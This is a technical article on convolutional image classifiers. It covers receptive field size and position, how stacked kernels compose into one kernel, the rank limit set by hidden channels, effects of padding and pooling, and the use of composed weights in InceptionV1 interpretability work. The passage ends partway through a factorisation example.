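# Effective receptive fields and composed kernels in convolutional image classifiers

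## Convolution layers, ReLU and the receptive field

A convolutional neural network is a function that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network computes these scores through a series of layers. In most layers, a small array of weights, the kernel, slides over the output of the layer below and measures how well each patch matches it. Training on labelled images sets the weights. Such networks recognised handwritten characters in the 1990s. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, trace their present popularity to 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat the best earlier systems at ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand classes.

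A unit is the value of one channel (one of the parallel maps that a layer produces) at one position. It depends on a few neighbouring units in the layer below, which depend on a few units further down, and so on down to the pixels. Every unit is therefore a function of the image, but the weights of its own layer are not enough to determine that function.

This function has two properties that are easily confused. Its extent is the set of pixels that can change the unit's value, and its pattern is the arrangement of light and dark in those pixels that raises the value. The extent follows from the architecture and can be computed from the kernel sizes and strides before training. The pattern depends on the trained weights and also on the image, because most networks apply a switch-like function, ReLU, between their layers. Knowing that a unit draws on a square of 14 by 14 pixels therefore doesn't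 show whether it responds to a corner or to a closed loop.

### What each layer computes

A convolution layer with a 3×3 kernel starts at the top left corner of a grey image, multiplies each of the kernel's nine weights by the pixel underneath, and adds the products. It then moves the kernel one pixel to the right and repeats, row by row, until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. Its entries are large where the image patch resembles the kernel and negative where the patch resembles the kernel with its signs reversed.

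Real layers have several channels on both sides. A colour image comes in with three (red, green and blue), and a hidden layer may have hundreds. A layer with m input channels and n output channels holds n × m kernels, one for every pairing. For output channel o, the layer runs each input channel c through the kernel that belongs to the pair, adds the m results position by position, and adds a constant, the bias b(o):

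y(o, i, j) = b(o) + Σ w(o, c, p, q) · x(c, s·i + p, s·j + q)

The sum runs over all input channels c and all k × k kernel positions (p, q), and the stride s is the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. This operation is strictly cross-correlation, because convolution in mathematics flips the kernel first. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the two are interchangeable when the network learns its kernels, and people in the field call both "convolution".

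A convolution layer applies the same weights at every position, so it can have many connections but few parameters. The first layer of LeNet-5, the digit reader described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998), has 122,304 connections but only 156 trainable parameters (six kernels of 25 weights, and six biases). Sharing weights also means that if the image shifts by a pixel, the feature map shifts with it but is otherwise unchanged.

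One can also write a convolution as a matrix. Dumoulin and Visin unroll a 4×4 image into a list of 16 numbers, so a 3×3 kernel becomes a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row holds the same nine weights in shifted positions and zeros elsewhere. Bias aside, a convolution layer is therefore linear, which makes it possible to multiply several layers together into one.

A k×k kernel cannot hang over the edge of the map, so at stride 1 each layer trims k − 1 rows and columns. The losses add up. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten 5×5 layers shrink a 240×240 image to 200×200, which cuts away 30% of it. The usual remedy is padding, a frame of zeros around the input. With input width i and p zeros on each side, the output width is

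o = floor((i + 2p − k) / s) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down. A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and one ring of zeros turns a width of 5 into 3. It also turns a width of 6 into 3, and the last row and column of the padded input then go unused.

To shrink the map, a pooling layer splits each channel into small blocks, such as 2×2, and keeps the maximum or average of each. It never mixes channels, and in most networks it has no weights to learn. In terms of extent, a 2×2 pooling layer is equivalent to a 2×2 convolution with stride 2.

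ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(x, 0), acting as a gate that passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map, however many layers it had. ReLU acts on one unit at a time, so it doesn't widen the region on which a unit depends.

Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which brings each channel to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. During training, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch of images. At inference they are constants, so the step y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. *Batch Normalization* (2015) describes this as a single linear transform. If the step directly follows a convolution, one can absorb both numbers into that layer's weights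 and biases and remove the normalisation step.

### A small digit classifier

The PyTorch tutorial *Neural Networks* (2017) contains a modern version of LeNet-5 that is small enough to analyse completely. Its input is a 32×32 greyscale image of a handwritten digit. A 5×5 convolution produces 6 channels, which pass through ReLU and 2×2 max pooling. A second 5×5 convolution produces 16 channels, which pass through the same two steps. The resulting 16 maps of 5×5, or 400 numbers, feed three fully connected layers of 120, 84 and 10 units, with ReLU after the first two. In these layers, each unit takes input from every number in the previous layer. The final 10 outputs are the scores for the digits 0 to 9. The network has 61,706 weights and biases, nearly four fifths of them in the 120-unit layer.

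The original 1998 network by LeCun et al. used a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. Its pooling layers took an average and applied a trainable coefficient and bias. Most of the 16 channels took input from only some of the 6 channels in the layer below, and each output was a distance to a target vector. These differences don't change the size of the receptive field, because both versions use the same kernel sizes and strides.

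LeCun et al. counted the 120-unit layer as a convolution. Its 5×5 kernels cover a 5×5 map, so each fits in exactly one place. On a larger image, the same weights would produce a larger map. On this view, the fully connected layers need no separate treatment.

### Kernels as pictures

A first-layer kernel multiplies pixel values directly, so its weights can be displayed as a small image, with positive weights light and negative ones dark or, in a colour network, with the three input channels as red, green and blue. The image shows what the unit responds to in the sense that, among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to the kernel gives the largest response.

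The method fails at the second convolution of the digit classifier, where each weight multiplies an entry in a pooled feature map, such as the amount of vertical edge near some spot, instead of a brightness. Each of the sixteen output channels has six 5×5 kernels. Printed as a grey square, each kernel shows only where one first-layer pattern counts for or against the unit, so a viewer who does not know the six patterns learns little from the squares.

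In a big network there may be hundreds of squares per channel. For a quick look, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, suggest compressing the input channels to three with a matrix factorisation and showing those three as colours. Applied to InceptionV1, a classifier of photographs, this reveals neat spatial structure, but Voss and colleagues concede that it explains little about what the weights do in the larger model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had already noted that visualising features was common practice, but mostly in the first layer, where one can project them into pixel space. To picture a later unit in pixels, one has to carry its weights down through all the layers beneath it.

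### The size of the field

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the set of pixels connected to it, directly or through other units, whatever the weights of the connections. *Size Matters* (2021) treats the field's size as an upper bound on the size of the patterns that a layer can detect. For example, a unit with a field 5 pixels wide cannot distinguish two digits that differ only outside that field.

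The terminology is inconsistent. LeCun et al. use "receptive field" for the patch in the layer directly below. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, do the same and call the region in the image the "effective receptive field". Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, make a more useful distinction. They call the whole image region the theoretical receptive field, and use "effective receptive field" for the part of it whose pixels have a non-negligible influence, usually a smaller area around the centre.

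The size takes only a few lines to derive. Height and width do not interact, so one dimension is enough. Number the layers from 1 to L, with kernel sizes k(l) and strides s(l), and let r(l) be the number of neighbouring positions in the output of layer l on which one unit at the top depends. At the top itself r(L) = 1. Now go down one layer. The leftmost of the r(l) positions draws on k(l) positions below. Each of the other r(l) − 1 positions shifts the kernel by s(l), which extends the span by s(l). Hence r(l−1) = k(l) + (r(l) − 1) · s(l), or

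r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive this recurrence and solve it. A quick route to their solution is to track the excess over a single position, e(l) = r(l) − 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides of the recurrence gives e(l−1) = s(l) · e(l) + (k(l) − 1), starting from e(L) = 0. Written out down to the image, this becomes

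e(0) = (k(1) − 1) + s(1) · (k(2) − 1) + s(1) · s(2) · (k(3) − 1) + …

and adding the 1 back gives the closed form:

r(0) = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) · … · s(l−1)

In words, a layer adds k − 1 steps to the field, and the length of a step in pixels is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A layer's own stride does nothing for its own field and widens only those of the layers above it. Padding and the number of channels do not appear in the formula. ReLU has kernel size 1 and adds nothing, and the same goes for batch normalisation at inference. (During training batch normalisation computes its statistics from all the activations in a layer, so Araujo, Norris and Sim count the field as the whole image.)

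In the digit classifier, the first convolution has a receptive field 1 + 4 = 5 pixels wide, and the first pooling layer widens it to 6. Neighbouring units now lie 2 pixels apart in the image, so the four steps across the second 5×5 kernel add 4 × 2 = 8 pixels, bringing the field to 14. The second pooling layer adds 2 more, for a total of 16, and its units lie 4 pixels apart. The 120-unit layer then adds 4 × 4 = 16 pixels, so its field is 32 pixels wide and covers the whole image.

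| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Output channels | Output map | Spacing of units in pixels | Field width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 28×28 | 1 | 5 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 14×14 | 2 | 6 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 10×10 | 2 | 14 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 5×5 | 4 | 16 |
| Fully connected 1 | 5 | 1 | 120 | 1×1 | – | 32 |
| Fully connected 2 | 1 | 1 | 84 | 1×1 | – | 32 |
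| Fully connected 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1×1 | – | 32 |

Running the recurrence downwards from one of the 120 units gives 5, 10, 14, 28 and 32. These are the widths of the maps it passes through, because the unit draws on the whole of each map. Le and Borji note that working upwards is more convenient, because one pass gives the field of every layer, while the downward calculation has to start again for each. Their example is a network that estimates human poses. After its three pooling layers with stride 2, each 11×11 convolution adds ten steps of 8 pixels to the field, which reaches 400 pixels.

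The formula also shows how fast receptive fields grow with depth. Three 3×3 layers cover 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels at stride 1 and 1 + 2 + 6 + 18 = 27 at stride 3. In general, L layers with kernel size k cover 1 + L(k − 1) pixels at stride 1 and k^L at stride k. Luo and colleagues describe growth as linear in the number of layers and multiplicative in subsampling.

At stride 1, each k×k convolution layer adds k − 1 pixels to the width of the receptive field, so five 3×3 layers cover 11×11 pixels. The width grows exponentially with depth when the stride equals the kernel size, the case with which *Kronecker Structure in Composed Convolutions* (Molina, 2026) starts. This technical blog post on the algebra of stacked kernels correctly gives 27×27 for three 3×3 layers and 243×243 for five in that case. However, it attributes the exponential growth to depth without accounting for the stride, even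 though it describes smaller strides as the common case.

### Where the field lies, and what happens at the border

Araujo, Norris and Sim give the two other numbers needed to locate a field. The effective stride S is the product of all the strides up to the layer in question. The effective padding P is the sum of the layers' paddings, each multiplied by the strides of the layers before it. With columns counted from zero, the field of the unit in column u runs from pixel column S·u − P to S·u − P + r − 1, where r is the width of the field. Its centre is (r − 1)/2 columns to the right of its first column.

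The digit classifier has no padding, so a unit in column u of the second convolution depends on pixel columns 2u to 2u + 13. The fields of the map's ten columns run from 0–13 at the left to 18–31 at the right. The digits in LeCun's data are at most 20×20 pixels, but LeCun et al. made the input 32×32 so that the end of a stroke, or a corner, anywhere in the digit could fall in the centre of a field at this layer. The centres of the 14-pixel fields cover the middle 20×20 pixels of the image.

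In a padded network, part of a border unit's receptive field lies outside the image. VGG-16, a photograph classifier from 2014, has a field of 212 pixels at its last pooling layer, with an effective stride of 32 and an effective padding of 90. The formula puts the field of a corner unit between columns −90 and 121. Only 122 of its 212 columns and 122 of its 212 rows overlap the image, so about two thirds of the field's area is zeros. These zeros mark the edge, and a network can use them to tell where in the image something is. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compares networks with and without zero padding at different distances from the border. The networks without padding got no position information there, and their accuracy dropped significantly.

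The formula gives the span of the receptive field, which can contain gaps. If a layer's stride is larger than its kernel size, the kernel skips some positions, and the units above receive no input from them. Dilated convolutions space out the kernel's weights. With dilation factor α, a kernel of size k spans α(k − 1) + 1 positions, and this value replaces k in the formula.

### Branches and skip connections

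So far each layer has had one predecessor. Inception networks run several branches side by side and join their outputs. ResNets have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. A unit in such a network depends on the image through paths of different lengths, each with its own r, S and P. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) therefore assigns each layer an interval of receptive field sizes, from the smallest among its paths to the largest.

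When the paths are aligned, the widest one sets the size of the field, because it contains all the others. Araujo, Norris and Sim define paths as aligned if, at every layer, they all have the same effective stride S and the same value of (r − 1)/2 − P, which fixes the centre. A skip connection around a 3×3 convolution with one ring of zeros meets this condition. The convolution has r = 3 and P = 1, the bare connection has r = 1 and P = 0, and both values come to 0. Such skip connections add narrower paths inside the field without changing the upper bound on its size. If the paths are not aligned, a layer may have no single field size. Araujo, Norris and Sim show a toy network with padding in only one of its two branches, where one output depends on six input samples and the next on five.

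Araujo, Norris and Sim also computed the fields of well-known ImageNet classifiers. The fields are 195 pixels wide for a version of AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50, 1,507 for ResNet-152 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of field size, so they conjecture that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for recognising objects. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge, because the networks also differ in depth, width and many other ways. MobileNet has a wider field than VGG-16 (315 pixels) and nearly the same accuracy with a twenty-seventh of the computation.

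On the usual 224-pixel input, even a corner unit in ResNet-50's last map has a theoretical receptive field that runs from column −239 to column 243 and so covers the whole image. Its neighbours' fields also cover the whole image, so the theoretical field does not distinguish one unit from another.

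## Composing successive kernels into one

Two convolution layers with nothing nonlinear between them are equivalent to one convolution layer with a larger kernel, which acts on the lower layer's input. If the lower layer is the first in the network, the larger kernel's weights multiply pixels and can be viewed as a picture. Most networks have a ReLU between their layers, which breaks the equivalence, but one can still compose the kernels as if every ReLU were absent. The result is the ungated composed kernel, which depends on the trained weights but not on the input image.

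### The composition rule

One dimension, one channel and no biases are enough to derive the rule. The lower layer has a kernel w1 of size k1 and a stride s1, and turns the input x into hidden values h. The upper layer has a kernel w2 of size k2 and a stride s2, and turns h into the output y:

h(j) = Σ w1(b) · x(s1·j + b)

y(i) = Σ w2(a) · h(s2·i + a)

Substituting the formula for h into the formula for y gives

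y(i) = Σ Σ w2(a) · w1(b) · x(s1·s2·i + s1·a + b)

The input value at offset m within the field therefore has the weight

u(m) = Σ w2(a) · w1(b), over all pairs (a, b) with s1·a + b = m

The composed kernel is a sum of copies of the lower kernel, one for each weight of the upper kernel. The copy for the weight at index a is shifted by s1·a and multiplied by that weight. Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2021) derive the same rule for networks without nonlinear steps in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks*. The composed kernel has stride s1·s2 and size k1 + (k2 − 1)·s1, which is the width of the theoretical receptive field. The upper layer's stride does not affect the composed kernel's weights. To add a third layer, one applies the rule again with the composed kernel as the lower one.

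Suppose the lower kernel is (1, 0, −1), which responds to edges by subtracting a pixel from the one two places to its left. The upper kernel is (1, 2, 1), which takes a weighted sum of three neighbouring edge responses. The composed kernel is then the sum of three scaled copies of the lower kernel, (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1), spaced by the lower layer's stride.

| Lower stride | Copies start at | Composed kernel |
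|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | (1, 2, 0, −2, −1) |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | (1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, −1) |
| 3 | 0, 3, 6 | (1, 0, −1, 2, 0, −2, 1, 0, −1) |

At stride 1, the middle pixel gets −1, 0 and 1 from the three copies, which sum to 0. The composed kernel is a broader edge detector. On the pixels 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, the lower layer gives 0, 4, 4 and the upper layer gives 0 + 8 + 4 = 12. The composed kernel gives the same result, 5 + 10 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 12.

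Kohn and colleagues point out that composing kernels amounts to multiplying polynomials. If the weights are coefficients, (1, 0, −1) becomes 1 − z² and (1, 2, 1) becomes 1 + 2z + z². Their product, 1 + 2z − 2z³ − z⁴, is the composed kernel at stride 1. When the lower layer's stride s1 is greater than 1, z^s1 replaces z in the upper polynomial. Swapping the two kernels doesn't change the result at stride 1, because the order of factors doesn't affect a product. At stride 2, the swap gives (1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1), which differs from the kernel produced by the original order.

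### Several channels, and how to compute the result

For images, the offsets run in both directions and the rule is otherwise the same. With several channels, every hidden channel h offers a route from input channel c to output channel o, and the routes add:

u(o, c, m) = Σ w2(o, h, a) · w1(h, c, b), over all hidden channels h and all pairs (a, b) with s1·a + b = m

Composing the kernels solves the display problem at the second convolution of the digit classifier. Each output channel there has six 5×5 kernels. If the pooling layer is treated as an average, composing these six with the layers below gives a single 14×14 kernel that applies directly to the grey image.

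Deep learning libraries already include an operation that composes kernels, the transposed convolution. It multiplies a copy of its kernel by each input value and places neighbouring copies one stride apart in the output, adding them where they overlap. Composing two kernels is the same operation, with the upper kernel as the input and the lower kernel as the weights. In PyTorch, as Molina notes, the call conv_transpose2d(W2, W1, stride=s1) returns the composed kernels. It treats each output channel's kernels in W2 as a small image with one channel per hidden channel.

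Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, also uses a transposed convolution to pass through a convolution layer. One can therefore compute a unit's composed kernel by removing each nonlinear step from the network, or replacing it with the closest linear one, and then taking the gradient of the unit's value with respect to the pixels. *Visualizing Weights* describes this method and calls the results "expanded weights". A practical advantage is that one need not know how the software stores the weights.

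### The Kronecker case

At stride 3 the copies in the example lie side by side without overlapping. The composed kernel is then the upper kernel with each weight replaced by that weight times the whole lower kernel. The composed kernel has this form, called a Kronecker product, only when the lower stride equals the lower kernel size. A smaller stride makes the copies overlap, and a larger one leaves gaps of zeros between them.

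Molina changes the input so that the Kronecker product still applies when copies of the kernel overlap. He cuts the image into overlapping windows and lays them side by side, so the same pixel appears several times. For two 5×5 kernels with stride 2, the Kronecker product on this enlarged input is 25×25. On the original image, the composed kernel is 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 pixels wide.

Like receptive fields, composed kernels grow as k^L only in the Kronecker case. VGG-16 has thirteen 3×3 convolutions at stride 1 and five 2×2 pooling layers at stride 2. The composed kernel at its last pooling layer is 212 pixels wide, whereas multiplying the layers' kernel widths would give 3^13 × 2^5, or about 51 million. Using 3-wide kernels at stride 2 in every layer is an intermediate case, with composed widths of 3, 7, 15 and 31 over the first four layers. This growth is also exponential, but its rate depends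 on the stride, not the kernel size.

### The limit set by hidden channels

Three upper weights and three lower weights give nine products. For the example, with the upper weights down the side and the lower weights along the top, they are:

| | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The stride determines which of these numbers fall on the same pixel. At stride 3 none do, so the composed kernel is the table read row by row. At stride 1, each weight of the composed kernel is the sum of the numbers on one diagonal from lower left to upper right.

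Every row is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the table is a matrix of rank 1, meaning it has only one independent row. Before overlapping copies are added, the full matrix of coefficients is the sum of one such table per hidden channel, so its rank is at most the number of hidden channels. In general, this matrix has a row for each pair of output channel and upper-kernel position, and a column for each pair of input channel and lower-kernel position.

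Molina sums this up as "channels act as rank" and infers that more hidden channels make a network more expressive. For the linear part of the network, that is true only up to a point. A matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns, so the number of hidden channels limits the rank only when it is smaller than both. In the digit classifier, the first convolution and its pooling layer together have 6×6 kernels on one grey channel, which gives 36 columns, and the second convolution gives 16 × 25 = 400 rows. The six channels between them therefore limit the rank. In VGG-16, the first layer has 64 channels, but its 3×3 kernels on three colour channels give only 27 columns, so without ReLU, 27 channels there could do everything that 64 can.

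Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Latency-Aware CNN Depth Compression via Two-Stage Dynamic Programming*, merge layers to make networks faster, and give an extreme case in which merging is counterproductive. A 1×1 layer reduces 100 channels to one, and a second 1×1 layer expands that one back to 100. The two layers have 200 weights in total, while the merged layer has 10,000, which still form a matrix of rank 1. *Accelerating Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Classification and Detection* (2015) instead splits a low-rank approximation of a trained layer into two layers that need less computation, with as many channels between them as the chosen rank.

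The rank limit does not apply to the matrix that maps a whole image to a whole feature map. Even with one hidden channel, each row contains the composed kernel shifted one stride from the row above, so the rows are linearly independent. Kohn and colleagues note that their single-channel networks have no such rank constraints.

### Which kernels a stack can produce

Two stacked 3×3 kernels with one channel have 18 weights. Doubling one kernel and halving the other leaves the composed kernel unchanged, so the stack has at most 17 degrees of freedom. A 5×5 kernel has 25 weights, so the stack can produce only some 5×5 kernels.

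In one dimension, two 3-wide kernels have 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, the same number as a 5-wide kernel. Kohn and colleagues show that they can produce every 5-wide kernel, because every real polynomial of degree four is a product of two real quadratics. Matching degrees of freedom are not always enough, though. Two 2-wide kernels have three degrees of freedom, the same number as a 3-wide kernel, but they can produce a kernel (A, B, C) only if B² ≥ 4AC, so they can produce (1, 2, 1) but not (1, 1, 1).

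Strides further restrict which composed kernels are possible. If a 3-wide kernel with stride 2 feeds a 2-wide kernel, the composed kernel (A, B, C, D, E) always satisfies AD² + B²E = BCD. Five equal weights violate this equation, so this pair of layers can't compute a plain average of five pixels.

Polynomials in two variables usually can't be factored. Kohn and colleagues use this to prove that, at stride 1, no stack of two or more single-channel layers with kernels larger than 1×1 can produce every two-dimensional kernel of the resulting size. Their smallest case is a pair of 2×2 kernels, which covers 7 of the 9 dimensions of the 3×3 kernels. For example, this pair can't produce the spot detector with −4 in the centre, 1 on each of the four sides and 0 in the corners. Matching the sides and corners requires one 2×2 kernel to have nonzero weights only on one diagonal and the other kernel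 only on the opposite diagonal, which makes the centre 0 instead of −4.

More hidden channels remove the restriction. He, Li and Xu (2021) prove in *Approximation Properties of Deep ReLU CNNs* that every 5×5 kernel is a sum of nine composed pairs of 3×3 kernels. In their construction, each lower kernel has a single 1 in one of its nine positions, so each hidden channel is a copy of the image shifted by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically. Each of the 5×5 kernel's 25 weights goes into one of the upper kernels. The kernel for the unshifted copy holds nine weights, those for the four horizontal and vertical shifts hold three each, and those for the four diagonal shifts hold one each. With one input and one output channel, nine hidden channels is also the point at which the rank limit no longer restricts a 3×3 pair. The theorem doesn't show that all nine channels are necessary.

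For single-channel stacks on images, the layer kernels can usually be recovered from the composed kernel. Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025), in *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, show that almost every kernel such a stack can produce comes from only one set of layer kernels, up to scaling and in some cases the order of the layers. With several channels, the layer kernels cannot be recovered, because one can mix the hidden channels in the lower layer by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the upper layer without changing any composed kernel.

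### Biases, normalisation and pooling

Biases leave the composed kernel unchanged and add a constant to the output. A bias b1(h) on hidden channel h reaches the output through all of the upper weights attached to that channel, so the merged bias is

b(o) = b2(o) + Σ w2(o, h, a) · b1(h), over all h and a

In the example, a bias of 3 in the lower layer adds 3 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 12 to every output. *From Deep to Shallow* (Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) gives the combined bias for two fully connected layers as W2·b1 + b2.

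Batch normalisation at inference, placed after a convolution with kernel w and bias b, folds in as

w′ = (γ/σ) · w

b′ = (γ/σ) · (b − μ) + β

*RepNAS* (2021) lists this step, for convolutions without a bias, among the standard ways of merging layers. The scale γ/σ differs between channels, so leaving it out would give the hidden channels the wrong proportions in the sum, as well as changing the contrast of the composed kernel.

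Average pooling is a convolution with fixed weights. As *Learning a Single Convolutional Layer Model for Low Light Image Enhancement* (2023) explains, a K×K average is, within each channel, a K×K kernel whose weights are all 1/K². Applying a two-wide average after the kernel (1, 0, −1) is equivalent to applying the single kernel (½, ½, −½, −½), a slightly blurred version of the same edge detector.

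Parallel branches whose outputs are added can also be merged into one kernel by padding the smaller kernels with zeros to the size of the largest and adding them together. The simplest branch is a skip connection, which passes every value on unchanged. *RepSR* (2022) merges it by adding 1 to the centre of the kernel that links each channel to itself. Kim and colleagues do the same, but only after merging the layers that the connection bypasses into a single convolution.

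Max pooling cannot be combined with the convolutions into a single kernel because it is not linear. It copies the largest value from each block, and the position of that value depends on the image, so no fixed weights describe it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a maximum of 1, so a linear step would map their sum, (1, 1), to 2, but the maximum of (1, 1) is 1. When Molina composes the layers of LeNet, he substitutes average pooling and leaves out the biases. The substitution can be far off for a single block, since the maximum of (8, 0, 0, 0) is 8 and the average is 2. The pooling layers in the 1998 version of LeNet-5 take averages, so the step is exact there.

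### Zero padding between layers

Padding the hidden map causes difficulty, but padding the image does not, because the composed kernel can be applied to the same zeros. Suppose both layers of the example have stride 1 and one zero of padding at each end, and every pixel of the image is 1. The lower layer outputs −1 at the left edge, where it subtracts a pixel from a padding zero, and 0 next to it. The leftmost unit of the upper layer then computes 1 × 0 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −2, where the first 0 is padding.

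Applying the composed kernel to the image with two zeros of padding gives −2 − 1 = −3 at the same position. This result includes the −1 that another lower unit would output just beyond the edge of the hidden map, where its receptive field would still cover part of the image. The layer-by-layer calculation uses a padding value of 0 there instead. One position further in, the two calculations give the same result.

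Kim and colleagues show the same mismatch between two 3×3 layers and the merged 5×5 layer. They fix it by giving the first layer all the padding, two zeros on each side, and the second layer none. The hidden map then extends far enough for the merger to be exact. *Structured Convolutions for Efficient Neural Network Design* (2020) uses the same arrangement when it splits a 3×3 convolution into 2×2 sum-pooling and a 2×2 convolution. But moving the padding changes the function a trained network computes, so Kim and colleagues move it before a final round of training.

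A bias in the lower layer can make the merged kernel's output wrong at the border, even when the lower kernel is 1×1. The hidden values inside the map include the bias, but the padding around them is zero. Merging the layers exactly would require padding the hidden map with the bias instead. *RepSR* avoids the problem by putting the 3×3 convolution first and the 1×1 convolution, which needs no padding, second.

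A padded convolution is multiplication by a fixed matrix, a fact *RepMLP* (2021) relies on, and the product of two fixed matrices is fixed. Shulzhenko and colleagues write that no formula independent of the input is known for merging two convolutions when the second has padding, which is too strong if it means that the composed map depends on the input. Padding does, however, prevent the use of one kernel at every position. Units near the border have their own composed kernels, found by leaving out the copies that fall on padding. In the example, the leftmost unit loses the first copy of (1, 0, −1), so its kernel is (0, 2, 1, −2, −1) instead of (1, 2, 0, −2, −1). On the image of ones it gives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, the correct value.

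In a deep network that pads every convolution, padding can change the composed kernel at almost every position. In VGG-16, the field of a unit in column u of the last pooling layer runs from pixel column 32u − 90 to 32u + 121. The image is 224 pixels wide and the map has seven columns, numbered 0 to 6. Only column 3 has a field that lies entirely inside the image, from 6 to 217. The same is true of row 3, so only the central position of the 49 in the map has the standard composed kernel. The digit classifier has no padding, so each of its channels has the same ungated composed kernel at every position.

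## Reading composed weights in trained networks

One can also compose kernels down to a hidden layer whose channels are already understood, rather than to the pixels, to see how those channels drive a unit higher up. In 2020 and 2021 a group of researchers, many of them at OpenAI, did this for InceptionV1 and published the results as the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill. Much of their work concerns five early layers, which from the bottom up are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The label mixed3b 208, for example, means channel 208 of layer mixed3b.

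*Visualizing Weights*, one of these articles, explains why researchers seldom look at weights above the first layer. A hidden weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the channels it connects respond to. The connection of interest is often between non-adjacent layers, so no single weight array contains it. There are also far too many weights to inspect one by one. The circuits articles address these problems by labelling channels, composing weights and factorising matrices.

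### Labels for the channels

The circuits researchers label hidden channels by feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the response of one channel. The final image shows a pattern that excites the channel strongly, and they print it next to the weights. They compare this image to the variable name that a programmer makes up when decoding a compiled program.

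Once two channels have been labelled with the patterns they detect, one can interpret the kernel that connects them, because each weight shows whether the lower channel's pattern at that position excites or inhibits the upper unit. One can also visualise the combination of input channels given by all the weights at a single kernel position. For a car unit, this shows windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. The method fails when one position responds to several unrelated things.

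A channel's label can be wrong, so researchers check it against photographs that excite the channel and, for some families of channels, against artificial patterns. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers, though these figures are the group's own judgement.

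### Composed weights between hidden layers

Voss and colleagues compute composed weights between hidden layers the same way they compute those on pixels, by taking gradients through the network with its nonlinear steps removed or made linear. Here, though, they take the gradients with respect to the units of a lower hidden layer instead of the pixels. The result contains one small grid of weights for each lower channel, so the researcher can pick out the channels with the largest weights and show them beside their labels.

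Composed weights help explain the channel mixed3b 208, which responds to a black-and-white centre. Its five strongest inputs in mixed3a are detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, but the weights from mixed3a don't show what those detectors respond to in turn. When the weights are composed one layer further, to conv2d2, the eighteen largest show that these connections together make the unit respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

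Voss and colleagues use composition most often to skip bottlenecks. In many branches of InceptionV1, a 1×1 convolution reduces the input to a few channels before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution, which saves computation. These bottleneck channels are hard to label because each mixes several signals. Multiplying the weights of the two layers connects the upper units directly to the wide layer below the bottleneck. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues note in *Zoom In* (2020) that this ignores one ReLU and that the result is a low-rank matrix.

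Weights composed over several layers often form smooth, rounded blobs of positive and negative values, like drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues show this pattern in the weights from conv2d1 to mixed3b 268. They call it typical but don't know how to interpret it.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series, concedes that computing composed weights without the nonlinear steps is "not a great approximation" of the network's behaviour. It defends the result as a guide to how a lower channel would have affected the upper one if the units in the layer between had been on. Composing weights across a bottleneck ignores only one ReLU, but each further layer adds another set of units that may be off.

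### Factorising the weights

The simplest way to reduce the number of weights is to look only at the largest. This leaves out a long tail of small weights, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the computation the tail contains. As an alternative, they group the input channels by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

Ordinary NMF approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Weights can be negative, so the circuits authors use a one-sided version:

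w(c, q) ≈ Σ a(c, f) · b(f, q), with every a(c, f) ≥ 0

Here c is the input channel, q runs over the kernel positions of all the output channels under study, and the sum runs over a small number of factors f. Each factor has a list a of nonnegative input-channel strengths and a spatial pattern b whose values can be positive or negative.

A made-up unit with four input channels and a kernel three positions wide shows what the restriction does:

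| Input channel | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fine dots | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blur | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain surface | −1 | 0 | 1 |

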